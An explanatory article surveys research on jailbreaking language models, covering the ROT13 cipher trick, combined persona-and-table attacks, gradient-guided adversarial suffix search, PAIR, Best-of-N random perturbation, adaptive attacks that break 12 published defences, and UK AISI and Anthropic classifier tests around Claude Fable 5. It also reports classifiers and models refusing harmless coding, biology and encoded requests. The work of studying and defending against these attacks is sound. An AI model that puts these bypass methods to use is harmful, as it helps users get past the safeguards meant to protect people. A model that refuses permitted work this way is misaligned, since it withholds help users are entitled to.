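OpenAI's worked example closely resembles one of the 2023 attacks. A user writes a request in ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and tells the model to answer without printing the decoded text. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16% of such requests and unclear replies to 62%, often because it misread the cipher. In OpenAI's example, o1 decoded the message in its chain of thought, identified it as a request for help evading the police, and refused.

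In this case a stronger model was also safer, because it used the same reasoning to decode the request and to check it against the rules. This supports the parity argument and is evidence against a more pessimistic reading of it, in which every gain in ability favours the attacker. OpenAI also found that o1 resisted a standard set of jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed those jailbreaks for models that do not reason in this way, and that attackers can adapt.

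*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) suggests why reasoning might help. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to give simple refusals, it refused plain harmful requests but often failed against unfamiliar attacks, such as a cipher or a request reworded in the past tense. When they drew 128 replies to each attack and counted the attack as defeated if at least one reply was safe, attack success rates fell by an average of 60%. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge it needed, but that refusal training did not reliably bring it out. This standard is very lenient, since a real user may see one of the other 127 replies. The stronger evidence is that training the model to reason through written safety guidelines made it considerably more resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

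Training a model to reason about safety does not erase what it learned earlier. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small open models on safety reasoning written by other models, most of them larger. The remaining unsafe replies were closer than the safe ones to what the small models would have produced before this training. The researchers then drew eight replies to each prompt and kept the one whose internal representation least resembled the earlier model's. This reduced attack success by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. The result resembles the influence of earlier objectives that Wei and colleagues described, but the models had been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so it can't show that the influence comes from pretraining.

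### Combining attacks that fail singly

In April 2026, Shida, Imai and Kansa of the company Aladdin Security tested whether techniques that a newer model resists individually still work when combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* describes their attack on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with both deliberative alignment and the instruction hierarchy. The attack combined an expert persona, a request that the model rate its confidence in its own answer, and a table contrasting a harmful answer with a harmless one, supposedly for teaching.

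| Elements used | Harm categories in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Table | 1 of 7 (14.3%) |
| Table + persona | 2 of 7 (28.6%) |
| Persona + self-rating | 3 of 7 (42.9%) |
| Table + self-rating | 5 of 7 (71.4%) |
| All three | 5 of 7 (71.4%) |

Shida and colleagues present the rise from 14.3% to 71.4% as evidence of mismatched generalization. In their view, safety training taught the model to handle each technique alone but not the combinations, which are too numerous to cover. They also propose that the extra tasks take up reasoning the model would otherwise use for safety.

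The data are too limited to support this. The table was the only element they tested alone, so they did not show that the model resists the persona or the self-rating when either is used alone. Combining all three elements worked no better than the best pair. They prepared ten requests for each category but calculated the rates by category, so the rates do not show how many of the 70 requests worked. The difference between one category and five could be due to chance.

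Even a solid result would not clearly favour mismatched generalization. Shida and colleagues give claims of an educational purpose as an example of *competing objectives*, and their table includes such a claim. They also did not measure whether the model was overloaded. The study does suggest that deliberative alignment has not made combined attacks obsolete, at least for a small open model.

### Whether the two explanations can be told apart

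Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because they had no access to the models' internals or training data. Many attacks fit both hypotheses. Refusal suppression gives the model instructions that conflict with refusing, but safety training may also have contained few requests with such rules. A forced opening likewise makes the reply start in an unusual way, and the model may never have learned to refuse after such a start. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) lists ten methods that mix causes, including the 2023 attacks.

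They also add a third cause, lack of robustness, for harmful content where the model has had some safety training but too little to withstand small changes to a prompt. This covers near-gibberish strings, which neither original hypothesis explains well, because such a string gives the model no instruction to obey and the request beside it is in plain English.

The hypotheses are also poor at predicting which attacks will work. AIM and Evil Confidant, two popular prompts, both combine role-play, instructions to be unethical and a fixed label at the start of the reply. On GPT-4, AIM succeeded on 75% of the requests and Evil Confidant on none. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against one and not the other, but the hypotheses give no way to predict that in advance. They also don't explain why a model that is sampled repeatedly can refuse a plain request many times and then answer it.

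A failed attack can be just as ambiguous, because the model may be refusing harmless requests too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small open models harmful and harmless requests on similar topics, written in look-alike characters. They measured the "harm gap", the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both, a gap of zero, compared with 0.82 in plain text. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, a gap of 0.61. A test with only harmful requests would make Llama look slightly safer than Qwen, although Llama had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

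Llama refused harmless requests mostly because of the instructions around them. When Zhang and colleagues kept the message announcing an encoding but wrote the request in plain text, Llama still refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 10% without the message. They credit Wei and colleagues' unicorn question as an early version of this control.

The hypotheses are easier to tell apart by looking inside a model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied two small open models, using one pattern of internal activity associated with harmful requests and another associated with refusing. With the DAN role-play prompt, the harm signal stayed strong while the refusal signal was weak, as competing objectives would predict. An attack that hid the request in program code suppressed both signals, as mismatched generalization would predict. A third attack, in which another model keeps rewording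 the request, produced a result that neither hypothesis predicts. It suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model answered anyway.

The harm signal returned while the models were writing their answers, strongly for DAN and the reworded requests and more weakly for the code attack. The refusal signal also returned for DAN and the reworded requests, but too late to stop the answer. Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the two signals rose together, in the prompt and during the reply, which cut average attack success to less than a quarter of its former level.

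## One attack for many requests and many models: the adversarial suffix experiments

People wrote most of the early jailbreaks by hand, and developers could train their models against the popular ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead used a computer program to search for an adversarial suffix, a short and often nearly meaningless string that an attacker adds to the end of an otherwise unchanged harmful request. A suffix that works on most harmful requests of a given kind is a universal jailbreak. Testers also use that term for attacks on deployed products with all their filters in place.

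The idea predates ChatGPT: in 2019, in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that make a model produce a chosen output regardless of the rest of the input. Such strings cut a classifier's accuracy in recognizing that one sentence implies another from 89.94% to 0.55%.

### How the search works

The search builds on the forced opening, in which Wei and colleagues asked the model outright to begin by agreeing. Zou and colleagues look for a string that makes such an opening likely, whether or not the string asks for it. The opening they aim for also restates the request, because if it were only a word of agreement, the program might find a string that changes the subject to something harmless.

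Let r be the request, s the suffix and y the desired opening. The program tries to minimize the loss

L(s) = −log p(y | r, s),

where p is the probability that the model begins its reply with y. The loss is zero when the model is certain to begin that way and grows as the opening becomes less likely.

With access to the model's weights, an attacker can calculate the gradient of this loss, which shows how it would respond to a tiny change in the input. For images that is nearly enough, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. But there is no token slightly different from "house", so the program uses the gradient only to shortlist promising changes. It starts from a placeholder of 20 tokens and repeats three steps:

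1. It uses the gradient to estimate which replacements of a single token would lower the loss most.
2. It tries 512 of these replacements on the model and measures the true loss for each.
3. It keeps the best one.

After 500 rounds, the program has tested about 256,000 strings. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, considered only one position in the string per round. This small difference raised the success rate for making Vicuna 7B print an exact harmful sentence from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with the new search. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the rate rose from 3% to 57%.

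To find a universal suffix, the program adds up the losses for many requests i and several models m:

L(s) = Σₘ Σᵢ −log pₘ(yᵢ | rᵢ, s).

A suffix fitted to one request on one model may exploit a quirk of either. A suffix that lowers the total loss across many requests and models has to exploit something they have in common. Zou and colleagues fitted a suffix to 25 requests, and got better results when they added each request only after the suffix had succeeded on the earlier ones than when they started with all 25.

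### Results on unseen requests and closed models

A suffix can generalize to other requests, other models, or later versions of the same model. The evidence is strongest for other requests. A single suffix optimized on Vicuna 7B worked on all 25 training requests and on 98 of 100 new ones. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the rates were 88% and 84%. When the program made a separate suffix for each request on Llama 2, it succeeded on only 56%, perhaps because several requests give the search a steadier signal than one.

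Zou and colleagues then optimized some suffixes on two Vicuna models and others on those two plus two Guanaco models, and tried both sets on closed models. The table shows the percentage of 388 new requests on which each method succeeded.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
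| Suffix from Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Whichever of these four worked | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The instruction to begin by agreeing is a simple handwritten attack that serves as a baseline for the search. The suffixes clearly beat it on every model except Claude 2. Optimizing them on more models made them much more effective against Claude 1 but slightly less effective against GPT-4. People usually quote the last row, which gives the attacker up to four tries per request. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also drew eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any one of them worked.

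The count of successful attacks was lenient in another way. Zou and colleagues defined success as a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, but their automatic test simply matched replies against a list of about 30 phrases, according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023). When other researchers later checked the test against human labels on 100 replies, it wrongly counted 23% of the harmless ones as jailbreaks.

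The suffix's success on closed models rose during the first half of the 500 optimization rounds and then declined, although the loss on the open models did not get worse. The suffix was probably becoming too specialized to the open models used to optimize it.

### The dispute over transfer

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used 13 open models to test the claim that the suffixes work on other models. They optimized three suffixes on each of the three sets of models that Zou and colleagues had found most effective. They measured a suffix's contribution as the success rate with it minus the rate without it. The average contribution was zero on Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B.

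Those three models had all gone through preference optimization, such as training from human feedback. Suffixes optimized on such models did not transfer reliably either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, and often failed even on the model they were optimized on. On Llama 2 13B Chat, three suffixes raised the success rate by an average of only four points.

Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples were much easier to break. Meade and colleagues made one by training a plain Llama 2 model on the chat version's answers. It gave harmful replies to 0.2% of ordinary harmful requests, but the search broke it within a few rounds. On this model and others like it, the suffixes also worked on requests in areas, such as hate speech, that the 25 requests used in the search did not cover. Meade and colleagues therefore dispute that a suffix works across many models,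 but largely confirm that it works across many requests.

The two studies conflict less than the title of the second suggests. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also used a stricter judge, a more varied set of requests and a 24-hour limit per search, and some searches on the stronger models reached that limit without finding anything. They say that suffixes that transfer to such models may exist but are hard to find reliably, which is their point. In 2025 they published a journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, in which they softened both the title and the claim, saying that the suffixes are "not consistently transferable".

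How long a suffix keeps working is harder to establish. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publication and expected the examples in their paper to stop working. A later version of *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) tested suffixes made on Vicuna. They worked 4% of the time on a January 2024 version of GPT-4, far below the earlier 34.5%, but 57% of the time on a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so that model had not obviously improved. The comparison is loose because Chao and colleagues used different requests, a different judge and a separate suffix for each request. Companies also change their models and filters without announcing it, which is why Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models. Even if a developer blocks a known suffix, an attacker can run the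 search again to look for another.

### When a suffix transfers

Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes did well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a rough copy of ChatGPT. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this idea on 20 open models, using 33 kinds of jailbreak and 313 harmful requests. To measure how similar two models are, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each one, the 100 others that each model represents most similarly internally. The more the two models' lists overlap, the more similar the models are. Jailbreaks that were strong on one model usually worked on similar ones, and no pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity isn't necessary for it.

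They then made models more alike by training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. They also trained the student on its own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing. In one pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, suffixes optimized on the retrained student worked better on the teacher than suffixes optimized on the original student. This supports the explanation for GPT-3.5. It also points to a risk for companies with closed models, since an attacker could collect the training data without sending any suspicious requests.

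The experiment does not establish Angell and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text and that mismatched generalization can't be the whole explanation. Training the student on the teacher's answers made the student's weaknesses a better guide to the teacher's, but the teacher's weaknesses could still be gaps in its safety training.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at the suffixes themselves. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four small open models, and tried each suffix on the other 99 requests. One might expect a suffix to carry over best to similar requests, but similarity of meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success. A better predictor was how far the suffix moved the model's activations away from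 its refusal direction, a direction in the activations whose addition causes refusals and whose removal suppresses them. If v is that direction and a the activations at the end of the prompt, this push is

push = (a without suffix) · v − (a with suffix) · v.

The push was linked to success on all four models. Together with two related measures, it explained between 19% and 69% of the variation, depending on the model.

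Ball and colleagues also changed the search to reward a larger push, which tests causation better than a correlation does. On Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below the original rate at two. The effect is in the predicted direction but tiny. They also found that suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was hard to jailbreak, worked on the weaker Qwen 2.5 more often than suffixes from Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2.

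### Letting another model write the attack

Chao and colleagues replaced the gradient with a second language model. In their method, PAIR, an "attacker" model receives a harmful goal and writes a prompt for the target model. A judge then classifies the target's reply as a jailbreak or not. If it isn't one, the attacker receives the reply and the verdict and writes a new prompt. The attacker's instructions suggest role-play, appeals to authority or logical argument, so its prompts read like the jailbreaks people write. PAIR needs no access to the target's weights, and researchers later used it to manipulate AI judges.

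By default, PAIR runs 30 of these conversations with up to three attempts in each, so it sends at most 90 prompts per request. With Vicuna 13B, it succeeded on 88% of 100 requests, compared with 56% for suffixes that each took about 256,000 queries to find. It succeeded on 73% of requests with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4, but only 4% with Llama 2 7B Chat and none with Claude 2.1. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took an average of 24 prompts. Chao and colleagues chose the judge for its few false alarms, but it missed 47% of the jailbreaks in their test against human labels, so the true rates may be higher.

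PAIR's prompts also transferred better than suffixes. Of the prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of suffixes. Chao and colleagues think this is because the prompts are in ordinary language, which different models interpret in much the same way. But the prompts almost never worked on the Claude models.

PAIR runs 30 conversations of three attempts each, so it relies more on trying many ideas than on improving one. This raises the question of how much an attacker could achieve with many attempts and no ideas.

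### Trying many times

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that repeated random changes to a harmful request can often get past a model's refusals. Their program scrambles some of the request's letters, changes capitals at random, and sends it. If the model refuses, the program tries again with a new random version, up to N times. With N at 10,000, it got harmful answers to 89% of 159 requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had answered 0.6% of the plain requests when asked once. The researchers read every reply that the automatic judge had flagged, because even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will make some in 10,000 tries.

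Most successes came early. On GPT-4o, 100 tries were enough for half the requests and cost $9. Similar random changes also worked on images and speech, such as varying the font and colour of text in an image, or the speed and background noise of speech.

The method works because a small chance adds up. If each of 50 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

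1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.077 ≈ 0.92.

A model that refuses 95% of the time therefore gives in to a patient attacker 92% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent. If the attacker sends the same prompt to a model at temperature 0, the fiftieth reply will be almost the same as the first. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a Best-of-N figure is meaningful only if the attempts differ, and that the difference must come from randomness in the prompts or in the target and its defences. Hughes and colleagues found that, after 500 attempts, randomly changing the prompt gave a success rate between 3.5 and 22 times as high as resending the plain request on the three models they highlight.

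Requests also differ in difficulty, so a failure is evidence that the next attempt will fail too. If half the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but 50 attempts succeed on only about half the requests, not 92%. An attacker's chance of success can also rise from one attempt to the next, as with PAIR, which uses its earlier failures to write later prompts. A company can lower the attacker's chances by suspending accounts that send many suspicious requests.

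Hughes and colleagues found that the negative log of the success rate fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts N, −log(success rate) = aN⁻ᵇ, with a and b fitted to each model. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Differences in difficulty between requests can produce this pattern. For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with N. But when many requests have a success chance per attempt close to zero, the easy ones succeed early and the hard ones keep failing, so the average chance of failure shrinks much more slowly.

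*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the power law is clean. It attributes a speed-up reported elsewhere at very large N to the limited number of requests in the datasets. This makes sense, because a finite set has a hardest request, and once attacks have succeeded on all the others, only that request's exponential is left. The power law is therefore useful for forecasting results on a particular set of requests, but extending it far beyond the data is risky.

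Best-of-N is a general procedure, but the prompts it finds often succeed by chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, these worked only about 20% of the time.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers have often tested their defences on a fixed set of known jailbreaks, or on the suffix search with its standard settings. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere showed how misleading such tests can be. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with a method suited to it.

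All their automated attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score the results and use the scores to propose better prompts. One version trains the attacking model with reinforcement learning, and another keeps a pool of prompts that a language model mutates. They also tried using gradients, but found them unreliable and generally recommend searching over ordinary text instead. The table gives the main result for each defence.

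| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special delimiters | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective text found by optimization | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Succeeded in every case |
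| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks if the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the model on a different task and compares its actions | 95% |

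Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them. The results for Circuit Breakers show how much the success rate depends on the attacker, since Best-of-N had succeeded on 52% of requests against it a year earlier.

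These attackers had advantages that a real one may lack. They had plenty of computing power, and those attacking detectors saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Knowing how the defence worked also helped, raising the attack's success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%. Nasr and colleagues defend these assumptions as standard in computer security, where a system should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. This is a fair test of robustness, but a defence that fails it may still be useful, and they accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers.

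Training on a fixed set of attacks failed in the same way with image classifiers. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training did help, and OpenAI later did this when it taught GPT-5-Mini the instruction hierarchy. Even then, researchers found protection only against the kinds of attack used in training.

People were still the best attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of the tests, the participants together broke every defence in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. That lead may not last, because AI agents now improve the search algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), *Autoresearch* experiments discovered attacks stronger than the existing ones.

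## Universal jailbreaks of deployed systems: UK government tests and the Claude Fable 5 order

Most of the experiments so far attacked a model by itself, or a defence that researchers had published. Commercial products usually have several safeguards. The company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs filters over the conversation, looks for patterns of misuse afterwards and can close an attacker's account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests such products with the companies that make them.

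The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) adds that such an attack lets a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, not just elicit one toxic statement. The answers also have to be good, and AISI's jailbreaks extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. "Universal" refers to the range of requests, so a universal jailbreak for one system may fail on every other. AISI also uses the term for attacks that cover only biological misuse.

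### What the AISI testers found

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. The time its experts needed varied enormously.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One system, different kinds of harm | About 10 minutes (other harms) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
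| Recent systems from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the testers broke the older system with an attack that was already public but had to develop their own for the newer one. The newer system took roughly forty times as long to break, but this figure comes from a single pair of systems, and the time depends on who is attacking and which tricks they already know. Davies calls it a rough measure. It also covers only the time needed to find an attack, and somebody who receives a finished jailbreak from its inventor may need very little time to use it.

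Safeguards against biological misuse are stronger partly because companies have built filters specifically for it. AISI also points out that a category with few harmless uses is easier to block without inconveniencing ordinary customers. Protection was uneven even within a category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not much harder to break. AISI compared models' resistance to attack, measured in a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly more resistant, but the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). The competition tested AI agents and did not measure the hours needed for a universal jailbreak, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but both fit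 Wei and colleagues' view that scale alone does not fix the problem. AISI attributes most of the differences to how much work companies put into their defences. It also warns of the parity problem that Wei and colleagues described, where a monitor is weaker than the model it watches.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Because a program can do the searching, the number of hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a less useful measure of security. Security then depends on how many attempts the program needs and whether the company notices them.

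AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so somebody will eventually release one without good protection. Strong safeguards on the leading systems can delay that point, and AISI argues that defenders can use the delay to prepare.

### Classifiers that watch the conversation

AISI credits the progress to safety training such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, to real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. These classifiers are smaller AI systems that read a conversation as it happens and can stop it because of what the user requests or what the model is writing. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that describes which content to block and which to allow, produces training examples from it, and trains the classifier on them.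 To make its biology classifier block fewer harmless questions, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions and retrained the classifier.

Classifiers make jailbreaking harder because the attacker has to get past both the model and the classifier. A prompt that gets the model to answer does not hide the answer from a classifier that checks the output. The classifier also isn't designed to help the user, so attacks that set helpfulness against safety should have less effect on it.

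Anthropic put its most extensive classifiers to date on Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. The same underlying model, with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, went to a small group of vetted organizations under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes how the cybersecurity safeguard works:

1. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic.
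2. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it.
3. The system decides whether to block the conversation by combining the two verdicts.

To train this system, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges about hacking and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks written by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent because it expected those to enable the most widespread abuse. When the system blocks a request, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, and the user receives a notice.

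The classifiers were good at recognizing undisguised attacks. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. On average they flagged an attempt after 27 of a possible 300 turns, so the model could do some work first.

Other tests involved attackers trying to evade detection. Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task, and let it rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. According to SC Media, it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. An outside tester found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester combined them with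 any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who could break the safeguards. In about 100,000 attempts, which took an estimated 1,000 hours, they found two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks and no universal one. AISI's result was less reassuring, because its experts made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. Since AISI had broken every system it covered in its 2025 report, this progress is probably better evidence of how long the safeguards would hold than the number of hours in the bounty. Anthropic wrote at launch that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is likely impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anybody used them at scale. For this reason it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers.

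This protection also blocks harmless requests, because Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to trigger on requests that were probably innocent, a buffer it calls a safety margin. In early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions switched to the weaker Opus 4.8 at least once. Since few customers are hackers, most of the requests that caused a switch were probably legitimate. The restriction was much broader for biology and chemistry at first, and Opus 4.8 handled most requests on those subjects.

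Cybersecurity is especially hard for classifiers because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. After the events of June, Anthropic published a list of what it wanted the classifiers to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
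| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing flaws already identified | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The dispute with the US government concerned the boundary between the two middle rows.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter on Friday, June 12, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access to both models by any foreign person anywhere in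 the world, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports the reason given in Lutnick's letter, which the news agency had seen. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. This fear explains why the order also covered Mythos 5, which a jailbreak of Fable 5 alone would not explain. Anthropic had already removed the cybersecurity safeguards from Mythos 5 for its vetted users, so using those abilities did not require a jailbreak.

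Unnamed administration officials said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. They also said that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns and could have avoided export controls by taking them more seriously. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI ten days earlier, and several of the outlet's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case.

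A source close to Anthropic disputed most of this, saying that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that company executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Reuters also reported, citing a person close to the company, that the government had helped test Fable 5 before release and approved its deployment.

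Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the most direct government testimony in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that a member of Congress asked him whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order by raising concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, as the source of the analysis. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

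Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the evening of the order, describes the evidence as a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. The company complied with the order but argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product, no leading developer could release a new model.

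More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Meanwhile, Anthropic tested whether other models could reproduce the findings in the Amazon report and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. The company's June 12 statement had mentioned only the discovery of flaws, not the exploit.

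On June 26 the government let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) describes users' complaints that the model now restricted coding tasks and refused basic biology questions.

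In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, which implies that the changes had reduced a real danger. Anthropic maintains that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

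### How general and how useful a jailbreak must be

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks of its classifiers by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic placed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in the minor group.

These categories depend on definitions that are not yet settled. In its launch announcement, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as something that lets a person use the model as if it had no safeguards. A jailbreak that worked only for biological misuse would not meet that definition, but AISI would count it as universal. Anthropic's later wording refers to a whole class of harmful behaviours, which is closer to AISI's definition.

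The meaning of "jailbreak" was also disputed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful information about explosives and other sensitive topics, along with its supposed system prompt. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a real one would have to bypass the core safeguards.

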